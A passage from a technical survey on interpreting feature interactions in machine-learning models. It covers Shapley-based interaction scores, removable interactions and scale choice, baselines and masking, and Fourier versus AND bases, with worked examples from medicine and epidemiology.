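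The labels led to a more informative description of the model of medical insurance costs. Smoking by itself raised smokers' predicted charges by about $18,800 on average. The other features increased that effect by an average of $7,198 in seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and reduced it by $8,804 in smokers with a lower index. A separate measurement of pairs identified body-mass index as the feature that interacted most with smoking. A reader can check such a description by changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the input, and Oh found that the resulting changes in the prediction correlated at 0.96 with the in-context effects.

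An earlier version of the work reported that smoking had almost no effect on its own. Oh traced the mistake to a rule that counted a feature as having a standalone effect only if it alone predicted as accurately as the full model. Any method that turns numbers into words can make this kind of mistake, even with correct numbers, if its rules for choosing the words are wrong.

The thresholds also affect how often the labels for trained models agree with those for the true functions. At the default setting, the two agreed in 95 per cent of cases. When Oh reduced the main threshold to a tenth of its default value, agreement dropped to between 60 and 70 per cent. Users set this threshold to the smallest effect they care about.

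All these results come from a single preprint. In them, the labels usually match the logic of a function, but Oh did not test the labels on readers, so the results don't show whether "gated" or "amplified" helps anyone predict what a model will do.

### Synergy, redundancy and independence

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, described a similar ambiguity in information theory. They measured the information that variables provide about a target as the reduction in uncertainty, in bits. Two variables can provide redundant information, which is available from either one, unique information, which is available from only one of them, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. The traditional score, interaction information, equals the synergy minus the redundancy. In one of their examples, the synergy and redundancy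 are each half a bit, so the score is zero.

With three variables, the sign of the score doesn't show whether all of them are needed to determine the target or any one is enough. Suppose the target is 1 when an odd number of three random binary variables are 1. Determining the target requires all three, and the score is +1 bit. If the three variables are instead exact copies of the target, any one is enough, but the score is still +1 bit.

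Williams and Beer replace the score with separate terms that are never negative. Each term can be put clearly into words, such as "information available either from the first variable or from the other two together". There are 4 terms for two variables, 18 for three and more than 5 × 10²² for eight, so a complete explanation is possible only for very small groups of variables.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure doesn't fully capture the concept, and *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) says that a decomposition without negative terms is surprisingly difficult even for three predictors. In the two-symptom AND alarm, for example, Williams and Beer's measure gives fever and low blood pressure 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, although the symptoms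 are independent. The OR alarm has the same values, because swapping "present" with "absent" and "sounds" with "silent" turns one alarm into the other. These values are less useful than Oh's labels to a reader who wants to know whether one symptom is enough.

Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, apply the same vocabulary to SHAP values. They take a feature's SHAP values across many cases and split them into three parts relative to a second feature. Synergy is the part that varies with the two features' interaction scores. Redundancy is the part of the remainder that varies with the second feature's own SHAP values after synergy has been removed from them too. Independence is the rest. The three shares add up to 100 per cent for each pair.

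They tested the method on one artificial model:

f = sin(2πx₁) · sin(2π(x₂ + x₃)/2) + x₄ + x₅

Here x₃ is an exact copy of x₂. As expected, the method found x₂ and x₃ completely redundant, and x₄ and x₅ independent of everything else. But relative to x₁, it classed x₂ as 79 per cent synergistic and 21 per cent independent. Most people would take the 21 per cent to be an effect that x₂ has without x₁. The model has no such effect, because x₂ appears only in a product with sin(2πx₁), which averages zero. Ittner and colleagues attribute the lower synergy to the presence of x₃, which a reader couldn't infer from the word "independent".

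Even "redundant" means different things in the two methods. Ittner and colleagues use it for features with overlapping contributions, such as x₂ and its copy. In Oh's experiments with near-copies, trained models mostly relied on one of the two, and boosted trees made the other "inactive" in 72 per cent of cases. Oh's label describes how the model uses a feature, not whether the feature repeats information in the data.

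### Reporting groups instead of scores

A reader may not need most of the scores. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, divide the features into groups that don't overlap and report one contribution for each group. For a prediction of bicycle rentals from ten features, n-Shapley values gave 751 nonzero scores. Their method, iSHAP, attributed the high demand mainly to two groups: a day that was dry and fairly warm for the season, and a Saturday with little wind.

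The method first tests each pair of features for an interaction, averaged over contexts, and allows features in the same group only if a chain of interacting pairs connects them. It then chooses the division with the smallest value of

(f(x) − sum of v(S) over all groups S)² + λ · (number of pairs inside groups)

where v(∅) is set to zero. The first part is small if the groups' joint effects add up to the prediction. The second part penalises large groups, because a single group of all the features would always add up perfectly and explain nothing. Finally, iSHAP calculates Shapley values with whole groups as the players.

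For the four-symptom alarm with a symptom-free baseline, a single group of all four symptoms has no error and a penalty of 6λ. Every other division has an error of 1. The explanation therefore depends only on λ. If λ is less than 1/6, the explanation is the single group with a contribution of 1, which is correct and easy to understand. If λ is greater than 1/6, the explanation is four separate symptoms with contributions of 1/4 each, and a reader does not learn that the symptoms interact.

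The pairwise test can also miss interactions. In the majority vote among three features, each pair's interactions in the two contexts cancel out if the test weights them equally. The test then detects no interaction, and each feature receives a separate contribution of 1/3. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss pairs in this way, but report that requiring a significant interaction improved their results overall.

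A group's contribution doesn't show how its features interact. Xu and colleagues explain a model's prediction that a 55-year-old Covid patient with hypertension and diabetes would survive. As a group, the patient's age and two illnesses contribute 10.2 percentage points through their separate effects and 18.6 through their interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two illnesses are less harmful at 55 than in older patients. This is plausible, but the interaction could also be positive because the second illness adds little harm once a patient has the first. To choose between these readings, we would need the model's outputs for smaller combinations of these features, which the short explanation leaves out.

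Xu and colleagues tested whether their explanations predict a model's output for new inputs made by mixing the features of two existing cases. On a credit dataset, iSHAP accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the output, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values. However, a program made these predictions by adding up the contributions, whereas the original version of the test asked people to make them.

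### Explanations written by language models

Many recent systems pass the scores to a language model and ask it for a readable explanation. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) did this for a model that predicts liver disease from laboratory results, age and sex. For one patient, the level of the enzyme GGT had a SHAP value of +0.20. GPT-4o wrote that the level indicated possible liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". High GGT can have that cause, but the prediction model received no data on the patient's drinking. The SHAP value shows only that this GGT level raised the predicted risk by 0.20 compared with the baseline.

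Automatic checks wouldn't catch this addition. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares each feature's rank, sign and value in the text with the SHAP table and has the language model correct any mismatch. The sentence about GGT would pass because all three are correct. These checks do catch cases where a language model reverses the sign of a counterintuitive score, an error that *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) also discusses. The same paper points out that if the prediction model never received a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, any mention of it must come from the language model.

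A language model has even more room for error when it describes interaction scores. In the order-two k-SII scores for the alarm, each symptom scores −1/4 and each pair scores +1/3. A language model could write, "Fever normally makes the alarm less likely, but this reverses when blood pressure is also low." That sentence matches the plus and minus signs in the table, but both of its claims are false, because the alarm stays silent whether fever occurs alone or with only low blood pressure.

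Readers may like such text without learning more from it. Seven people, five of them laypeople, rated the explanations by Dwiyanti and colleagues. The laypeople's average rating rose from 1.55 out of 5 for SHAP charts alone to 3.28 with the tailored text, but the ratings measured whether they felt they understood the model, not whether they could predict its output. Similarly, clinical explanations in *NEURON* (2026) scored 0.793 for "sensemaking", compared with 0.270 for the raw SHAP values, even though the raw values added up exactly to the predictions.

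In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues measured performance instead. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, standing in for non-expert readers, on five tasks about forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. Written explanations did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of the tasks. In one, the judges had to estimate how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the SHAP values and the model's general accuracy figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the text, a difference that could be due to chance. In another task, the text made them less likely to notice that a forecast was unreliable because the input was unusual. These results are a reason to test people, but they are not evidence of how people would perform.

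Fixed sentences are safer in one respect, because a template can't introduce a mention of alcohol. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) generates sentences from statistical tests on SHAP values, including tests for how one feature depends on its most prominent partner. In a model of metabolic syndrome, patients whose albuminuria (a measure of protein in the urine) was at level 2 had significantly different SHAP values from other patients only if their triglycerides were above average. Kim and colleagues conclude that this level has a more significant impact when triglycerides are high.

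The tests don't establish a larger impact, though a reader could easily infer one. A difference can be significant in one group and not in another simply because the first group contains more patients. To show a larger impact, Kim and colleagues would have to test the interaction, that is, whether the effect differs between the two groups.

### What a reader may say about the alarm

For a patient with all four symptoms and a symptom-free baseline, fever has a standalone effect of 0 and an in-context effect of 1. A reader may therefore say, "Fever by itself adds nothing to the alarm's output, but in this patient the other symptoms amplify its effect to 1." This statement is true and its comparison is explicit, and a reader can correctly predict from it that the alarm will stop if the fever goes away.

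The other three symptoms have the same effects and the same label. These measurements use ten of the alarm's sixteen outputs: those for no symptoms, each symptom alone, each group of three and all four. An alarm that also sounded for exactly two symptoms would therefore get the same labels. Oh's separate measurement of pairs covers the six missing outputs, and only then can the reader add that the alarm needs all four symptoms.

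If the patient has every symptom except confusion, the label for fever depends on the baseline. When the baseline is a patient with no symptoms, fever is inactive because the output is 0 for all four inputs. When the baseline is a population in which each symptom occurs in half of all patients, fever is gated because it has a standalone effect of 1/16 and an in-context effect of 0. The pair measurement then gives −1/4 for fever with confusion and 0 for fever with each of the other symptoms. The reader may say that fever makes no difference in this patient because the patient is not confused.

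If the patient lacks both confusion and a fast pulse, fever is still gated, but every pair that includes fever scores 0, because adding only one of the missing symptoms leaves the alarm silent with or without the fever. To find out what prevents fever from having an effect, the reader would have to change fever, pulse and confusion together, and neither the labels nor the pair scores include that measurement.

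## The sceptical view that an interaction depends on the scale of the output

Sceptics object that an interaction may come from the units of the model's output, which the views described so far take as given. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a driver who has to cover 100 kilometres. The same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when the driver goes from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes from 60 to 70.

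*Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) calls an interaction removable if the effects become additive when the outcome is expressed on another scale. The new scale must keep the outcome's values in the same order, but it may stretch some parts of the range and compress others, as a logarithm does.

### A classifier that only adds up evidence

Suppose a model estimates the risk of an illness by adding up evidence in log-odds. Each of two symptoms adds 2 to a starting value that depends on the patient's other features, and the model converts the total L to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

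| Starting log-odds | Probability with neither symptom | With one | With both | Interaction in log-odds | In probability | In log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.74 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.74 |

On the probability scale, the symptoms seem to reinforce each other in the first patient and to be partly redundant in the third, although the model treats both patients the same way. This happens because a step of 2 in log-odds changes the probability most near 0.5 and less near 0 or 1. For the first patient, the interaction is positive, zero or negative depending on the scale.

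Adding a third symptom also produces a higher-order interaction. If the log-odds start at −4 and each symptom adds 2, the probabilities for zero to three symptoms are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. Each pair then has a dividend of 0.50 − 2 × 0.12 + 0.02 = +0.28, and the triple has a dividend of 0.88 − 3 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.12 − 0.02 = −0.28. All seven dividends would count as salient by the 5 per cent threshold that Quanshi Zhang's group uses. In log-odds, only the three single-symptom dividends are non-zero, so the sparsity that supports the logical-pattern view depends partly on the scale of the output.

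The log-odds scale isn't neutral either. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), written for epidemiologists, gives an example in which the risk of an outcome is 0.02 with neither of two factors, 0.05 with only the first, 0.07 with only the second, and 0.10 with both. The two effects add exactly on the probability scale but have an interaction of −0.56 on the log-odds scale. Any two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on some scale, so a claim that two features do or don't interact is incomplete unless it names the scale.

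### From the output to the process

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers an experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the loss is greater in one condition than in the other. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, but a researcher who concluded that people forget faster in that condition would be making a claim about the quality of the information in memory. Loftus draws four curves that could connect the two. With the same data, the interaction keeps its direction under two of the curves, disappears under the third and reverses under the fourth.

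Wagenmakers and colleagues found that psychologists had largely overlooked this problem. They classified only four of the 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* as non-removable. They also showed invented results to 100 people, mostly students and professors, and only four recognised that the interaction was removable. None of the 14 introductory textbooks they checked mentioned removable interactions.

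However, the sceptics write that they have "no problem whatsoever" with interpreting interactions at the level of the observed data. They object only when someone extends the conclusion to the process behind the data. They would therefore allow a reader to say that two words lower a model's log-odds by 3 more than their separate effects would, because this describes the output. But a claim that the network uses a particular pattern is about a process, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

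### Reversals

No order-preserving scale can turn an increase into a decrease. In the "not good" example, "good" raises the output on its own but lowers it after "not". The interaction is the second effect minus the first, a negative number minus a positive one, so it is negative on every order-preserving scale, although its size can vary. Oh labels this pattern "reversed".

"Bad" and "awful", by contrast, each lower the output whether or not the other word is present. If we stretch the bottom of the scale so that −3 becomes −4, the two effects of −2 add up to the combined output and the interaction of +1 disappears. Such a scale always exists for two features if each moves the output in the same direction whether or not the other is present.

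With only two features, a reader can detect a reversal from the scores. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-factor experiment is always uninterpretable. In a two-feature model, the three effects correspond to the two SHAP values and half the interaction. For "not good", half the interaction is 1.5 in size, larger than the SHAP value of 0.5 for "good", so there must be a reversal. For "bad" and "awful", half the interaction is 0.5 in size, smaller than the 1.5 of either SHAP value (both are −1.5), so the interaction is removable. This comparison no longer works with more features, because SHAP values then average over many contexts.

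Reversals matter in practice because they change what someone should do. Berrington de González and Cox cite a British study of one type of hormone replacement therapy. Compared with women who had never used it, users of normal weight had a 54 per cent higher risk of endometrial cancer, while obese users had a 33 per cent lower risk.

An interaction can also survive without a reversal if the features have three or more values. Loftus gives this table of probabilities, in which each step up or to the right raises the output:

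| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **q** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **p** | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Suppose the row and column effects added up on some scale. Since 0.70 is greater than 0.65, r + b would be greater than q + c. Since 0.45 is greater than 0.35, q + a would be greater than p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But the table has 0.50 for r with a and 0.55 for p with c, so no such scale exists.

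A similar test works for three features that are each either present or masked. If the effects are additive and fever raises the output more than low blood pressure does in one context, it must do so in every context. Suppose fever alone gives a probability of 0.4 and low blood pressure alone gives 0.3, but in a confused patient fever gives 0.6 and low blood pressure gives 0.7. Confusion must then interact with at least one of them on every scale. The reader can say that confusion changes which of the two matters more.

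### When the sign of a higher-order dividend survives

A dividend adds half of a group's outputs and subtracts the other half. To find out whether its sign depends on the scale, we can list the added and subtracted outputs separately, each from largest to smallest, and compare the lists place by place. If the added output is at least as large in every place and larger in at least one, the dividend is positive on every order-preserving scale. If the added output is larger in some places and smaller in others, we can make the dividend positive or negative by stretching different parts of the scale.

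For the triple in the additive classifier, the added outputs are 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12, and the subtracted outputs are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.02, which gives an interaction of −0.28. When the two lists are compared in order, the added output is larger in the first and last pairs and smaller in the middle two, so the sign of the interaction depends on the scale.

The same is true of any group in which every feature raises the output in every context. The output for the whole group is the largest, and the formula adds it. The second-largest added output comes from a set that lacks at least two features. Restoring all but one of the missing features gives a larger output, which the formula subtracts, and there are at least two ways to do this. The largest added output is therefore larger than the largest subtracted one, but the second-largest added output is smaller than the second-largest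 subtracted one. This strongly supports the sceptics, because it means that no dividend of order two or more in such a model has the same sign on every scale. The result also holds if some features always lower the output.

Changing the scale cannot remove the alarm's interaction, because a symptom often has no effect at all. The alarm's only nonzero output is v(all four), which the formula adds, so the fourth-order dividend is positive on every scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline, because they depend on an effect being exactly zero. An experiment cannot establish that with certainty. We can check a model's outputs exactly, but a small change to the model can still make the interaction removable.

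Suppose a second alarm starts with log-odds of −35, and each of the four symptoms adds 10. With all four, the log-odds are 5 and the probability is 0.993. With three, they are −5 and the probability is 0.007, and with fewer it is practically zero. The fourth-order dividend in probability is 0.97, almost the same as in the original alarm, but there are no interactions in log-odds.

"The alarm sounds only when all four symptoms are present" describes both alarms well, and a nurse needs nothing more. A developer would learn more about the second alarm from "each symptom adds 10, and the total has to exceed 35". From that description, the developer could also predict that any three symptoms will be enough if someone raises the starting value to −25.

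If the hospital rounds the second alarm's probability to 0 or 1, its output matches the original alarm's. Rounding merges different values, so no change of scale can undo it. A process that only adds up evidence can therefore produce a fourth-order interaction that remains on every order-preserving scale. It can't produce a reversal, with or without rounding, so a reversal is a better sign than a borderline case that the evidence itself isn't additive.

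### Choosing a scale for a reason

Berrington de González and Cox reply that readers who accept only reversals would overlook important interactions. They also warn against choosing a scale just because it removes an interaction. Taking the cube root of an outcome might remove one, but the result is hard to interpret unless the outcome is a volume. On this view, the user's question should determine the scale.

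*A Tutorial on Interaction* illustrates this with the risk of lung cancer:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

On the additive scale, the interaction is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = +2.99 percentage points. On the multiplicative scale, which compares ratios of risks, it is (4.50 × 0.11)/(0.95 × 0.67) = 0.78, and a value below 1 means the joint effect is smaller than the product of the separate effects. A health service that wants to prevent as many cases as possible should use the additive scale. Asbestos adds 3.55 percentage points to a smoker's risk and only 0.56 to a non-smoker's, so the tutorial recommends removing it from smokers' homes first. Ranking the groups by risk ratio, which is 4.7 for smokers and 6.1 for non-smokers, would put non-smokers' homes first.

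Probabilities also support conclusions about individual cases, because they are proportions of people. If more people would fall ill with both exposures than with the first alone and the second alone put together, some people must fall ill only when they have both. To apply this to the alarm, suppose half the patients in a population have a fast pulse and half, independently, are confused. If we give everyone both fever and low blood pressure, the alarm sounds for a quarter of them, and if we give everyone only one of the two, it sounds for nobody. So for some patients, those with a fast pulse and confusion, the alarm sounds only with both fever and low blood pressure.

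Even this conclusion does not reveal a mechanism. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) reports that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman links biological independence to additive effects. The tutorial gives a counterexample, a disease with two independent stages that each occur in 1 per cent of people. One exposure raises the risk of the first stage to 2 per cent, and another raises the risk of the second to 5 per cent. The risk of disease is then 0.01 per cent with neither exposure, 0.02 per cent with the first, 0.05 per cent with the second, and 0.10 per cent with both. There is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. But 0.10 is greater than 0.02 + 0.05, so some people need both exposures to fall ill, even though neither exposure affects the stage on which the other acts.

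Berrington de González and Cox also discuss a three-factor example, a study of oral cancer in Indian men. The odds ratios compare each group with men who neither smoked, chewed tobacco nor drank alcohol:

| Habits | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| smoking | 2.45 |
| chewing | 9.27 |
| alcohol | 2.56 |
| smoking and chewing | 8.53 |
| smoking and alcohol | 4.81 |
| chewing and alcohol | 24.28 |
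| all three | 16.34 |

The formula for a third-order dividend gives −8.0 for these figures. If we multiply and divide instead of adding and subtracting, it gives 0.95, close to 1, which would mean no interaction. On the multiplicative scale, the pairs explain nearly everything, and Berrington de González and Cox trace the main departure to smoking and chewing.

Smoking raises the odds ratio from 1.00 to 2.45 in men with neither of the other habits, but lowers it from 24.28 to 16.34 in men with both. This reversal, if real, would remain under any change of scale, but the confidence intervals for 24.28 and 16.34 overlap, so it may be due to chance.

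### The scales that published methods use

Loftus calls his warnings superfluous when we know the exact function that connects the measurement to the quantity of interest. This is true of a two-class classifier, where a known formula converts log-odds to probability, so a user can compute interactions on both scales. But knowing the formula doesn't make log-odds the network's true scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that behind any psychological quantity there may be others, such as the firing rates of neurons, each with its own scale. A network likewise has many layers before its final score.

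Papers on interaction scores tend to choose a scale by convention. Ren and colleagues use log-odds, following an earlier paper. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) introduce *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions in long inputs. For sentiment classification, they use the logit of the positive class. For generated text, they use the negative log-perplexity of the original answer, which is the average log probability of its words or word parts. They call this a "well-established practice" and mention alternatives such as the similarity between texts. Xu and colleagues reported their results for the Covid patient in percentage points, on the probability scale. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report their assumptions, but they don't list the output scale as a separate item among the five choices they use to organise attribution methods.

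The right scale depends on the question. A lender needs probabilities to see how two features affect the expected number of defaults, while a developer checking whether a model combines evidence additively needs log-odds. Interactions in log probability show whether features together multiply the probability of an answer by more or less than the product of their separate effects.

When there are more than two classes, a logit is the raw score for one class, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' scores. If two words add 5 to every class's score only when they appear together, each logit has an interaction of 5, but no probability changes. A higher logit for a class doesn't always mean a higher probability, so even a reversal in the logit may not appear in the probability.

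Epidemiologists have also had trouble with scales chosen by convention. *A Tutorial on Interaction* cites a review of 75 studies, in which 61 per cent assessed interaction but only one study reported an additive measure. It suggests that researchers used the multiplicative scale because standard software produces it automatically. The tutorial recommends reporting both scales, and Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend checking whether a pattern holds under several plausible transformations. A user of interaction scores can recompute them on different scales without running the model again, because the outputs for the masked inputs are already available.

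### What the impossibility theorems cover

Choosing a suitable scale doesn't guarantee that a score will answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, any attribution method that is linear and complete (also called efficient) can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. This includes inferring how the model behaves near a given input and whether it relies on a spurious feature. They recommend defining the task precisely, after which running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex methods.

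Sarpong and Commey summarise this result as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues claim less than that, and their theorems are about scores for single features. A similar result for interactions is plausible because the k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices are also linear and efficient, but it would need its own proof.

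We can establish a weaker limit without a theorem. For a patient without a rash, masking could not distinguish the original alarm from the one that also monitored rashes. Numerical features raise the same problem. If the patient's temperature is 39 degrees and the baseline is 37, a reader can't work out what the model would do at 38, even from a complete list of dividends.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about rankings of strongly correlated features. Equally accurate models may rank two such features in opposite orders, in which case a single ranking that places one above the other must be wrong about at least one of the models. The same argument would apply to interactions if equally accurate models ranked two of them differently, but someone would first have to show that they do. Even then, the result would be about retraining, and would not prevent anyone from accurately describing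 the interactions of one trained model on a stated scale.

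## Whether an interaction survives a change of baseline or of mathematical basis

Even when the output scale is agreed, an interaction score depends on the baseline and the mathematical basis. The basis is the set of simple patterns whose weighted sum reproduces the model's outputs. Harsanyi dividends use AND patterns, but other patterns can reproduce the same outputs exactly. In 2024, two groups of biologists disagreed about both the baseline and the basis, and drew opposite conclusions from the same protein measurements.

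### Moving the baseline

Suppose a model multiplies three features that each have the value 2, so the output is 8. If the baseline is 0, masking any feature makes the product 0. The third-order dividend is then 8 and every other term is 0, so a reader would conclude that the features matter only together.

If the baseline is 1, the output is 1 with every feature masked, 2 with one restored, 4 with two and 8 with all three. Each single feature has a dividend of 2 − 1 = 1, each pair 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the triple 8 − 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 − 1 = 1. With the constant, that makes eight terms, each equal to 1. A reader would now conclude that each feature matters as much alone as in any combination.

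| Baseline of every feature | Constant | Each feature | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | −9 | 3 | −1 |

Each row adds up to 8 when all three features and all three pairs are counted. The terms come from writing each feature as its baseline plus its distance from the baseline, b + (x − b), and multiplying out the three brackets. The term for a group of features is the product of its members' distances and the other features' baselines. A baseline of 0 therefore removes every term except the triple.

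For a product of two features, the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). When both features are 2, it is +4 if both baselines are 0, but −2 if the second baseline is 3. The sign depends only on whether the two features lie on the same side of their baselines. Dividing the interaction by both differences, x₁ − b₁ and x₂ − b₂, always gives 1, so a reader can say without naming a baseline that each extra unit of one feature raises the effect of a unit of the other by 1. This works because the effect of each feature in a product changes at a constant rate as the other feature changes. In most models, the result of the division would also depend on the baseline.

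### True to the model or true to the data

Methods that average over a dataset can use marginal masking, which draws on all cases, or conditional masking, which draws only on cases that match the features left in place. When features are correlated, one type of masking can show an interaction where the other shows none.

Consider a model that sounds an alarm for fever and ignores the pulse. Half of all patients have a fever, but among those with a fast pulse, 80 per cent do. For a patient with both symptoms, v(∅), the output with both hidden, is 0.5, and the output is 1 whenever the fever is visible. With only the pulse visible, marginal masking gives 0.5 and conditional masking gives 0.8. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 with marginal masking and 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 with conditional masking. Because the model doesn't use the pulse, the −0.3 reflects the overlap in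 the data between what a fast pulse and a fever reveal, not how the model combines them.

Marginal masking has the opposite weakness. Suppose two sensors measure the same pulse, and a model outputs 1 if they disagree and 0 otherwise. The sensors always agree in the data, and half the patients have a fast pulse. For a patient with two fast readings, conditional masking gives an output of 0 for every set of features, so there is no interaction. Marginal masking replaces a hidden reading with one from a random patient, so the average output is 0.5 when only one sensor is visible. The interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −1. This correctly shows that the model responds to disagreement, but only by using pairs of readings that no patient in the data has.

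Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and true to the data, and Oh concludes from earlier work that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails needs the −1. A doctor deciding whether to take a second measurement may prefer the −0.3, because it reflects the overlap between the two measurements. For a claim about how a model combines its inputs, marginal masking is the better choice, because it can't create an interaction with a feature that the model ignores. But Oh notes that marginal masking can force a model to extrapolate to unrealistic inputs, and the model's behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real ones.

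### Patterns of parity

Once we have chosen a baseline and a form of masking, the value function is fixed, but we can still describe it in different ways. The Fourier basis uses parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. A group T adds its coefficient F(T) to the output when an even number of its features are unmasked, and subtracts it when the number is odd. The formula is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · sum over all sets S of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S)

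Here n is the number of features, and |S ∩ T| is the number of features in T that S leaves unmasked. So each coefficient is an average of all the model's outputs, some with their signs reversed.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its three features are present, and 0 otherwise. The constant is 1/2, the coefficient of the triple is −1/2, and all other coefficients are 0. The output is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when an odd number of features are present, and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 when an even number are.

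The AND description of this model is much longer than its Fourier description. Each single feature has a dividend of +1, each pair has 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and the triple has 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = +4. A reader would see conflict in every pair and strong synergy in the triple, though the model follows one short rule. The alarm, by contrast, has a single AND term but sixteen Fourier terms, each of size 1/16.

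The table shows how many terms, apart from the constant, five three-feature rules need. The OR terms are those of Quanshi Zhang's group.

| Rule for three features | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three present | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| At least one present | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| An odd number present | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| At least two present | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Number of features present | 3 | 3 | 3 |

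### Why Kang and colleagues start with the Fourier basis

Kang and colleagues use the Fourier basis in SPEX because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. Suppose a model adds up ten features, each worth 1, and every output has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The tenth-order dividend should be 0, but it adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, more than six times the size of any real effect. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 1,024 outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of about 0.2/32 = 0.006, while the coefficients for the ten features each have a size of 0.5. The largest dividends would therefore be mostly noise, but the ten largest Fourier coefficients after the constant would be the real ones. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched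 for AND terms directly, failed in practice because it amplified errors in this way.

SPEX therefore fits a short list of Fourier coefficients and derives the AND terms afterwards:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · sum of F(T) over all groups T that contain S

In the three-feature parity model, only the triple contributes, with a coefficient of −1/2. Multiplying that coefficient by −2, 4 and −8 gives dividends of +1 for each single feature, −2 for each pair and +4 for the triple.

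These multipliers also enlarge any error that remains in the Fourier coefficients. For a group of ten features, an error of 0.001 becomes an error of about 1. Fitting the Fourier coefficients first helps because the fit sets most of them to exactly zero, which removes their noise. But it may also remove real coefficients that are small, and an AND over ten words consists of 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024. Such a pattern affects only one of the 1,024 ways of masking the words, so losing it would barely change the result of a test on randomly masked inputs. The derived AND terms describe the network only as well as the fitted approximation does.

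### What a short list shows

Zhang's group treats a short list of AND and OR interactions as evidence that a network uses those patterns. By the same reasoning, a short list of Fourier terms would be evidence that it uses parity patterns, so the length of a list means little unless we name the basis.

The proportion of nonzero terms is even less informative. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ possible terms, so any list a computer could store would contain almost none of them. We learn more from the number of terms and how well they predict outputs not used in the fit.

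A model can also appear to have structure in one basis but not in another. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the same research team, reports that interactions in language models are hierarchical, meaning that large groups come with their subgroups. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the team took the groups with the largest Fourier coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. On average, more than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients. The alarm would score 100 per cent on this test, because its one AND term produces a Fourier coefficient for every subgroup. The hierarchy helps find coefficients with fewer runs of the model, but it doesn't establish that a model responds to the smaller groups separately.

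Low order is more robust, because the maximum order is the same in the AND and Fourier bases. An AND over k features expands into at most 2^k Fourier terms, all within the same k features, and each Fourier term likewise expands into at most 2^k AND terms. If a model has ten AND terms of at most three features each, it has at most 80 Fourier terms, none involving more than three features.

### One set of protein measurements

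In the protein dispute, researchers tested these ideas on real data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Biologists make versions of a protein that differ at a few positions, or sites, and measure how well each one works, for example how tightly an antibody binds to a virus. They call interactions between sites epistasis. In many studies, they describe each version by its mutations relative to one reference protein, the wild type. The wild type is then the baseline, and the effects defined this way are Harsanyi dividends. Unlike the outputs of a fixed model, the measurements contain noise, and some versions may be missing from the data.

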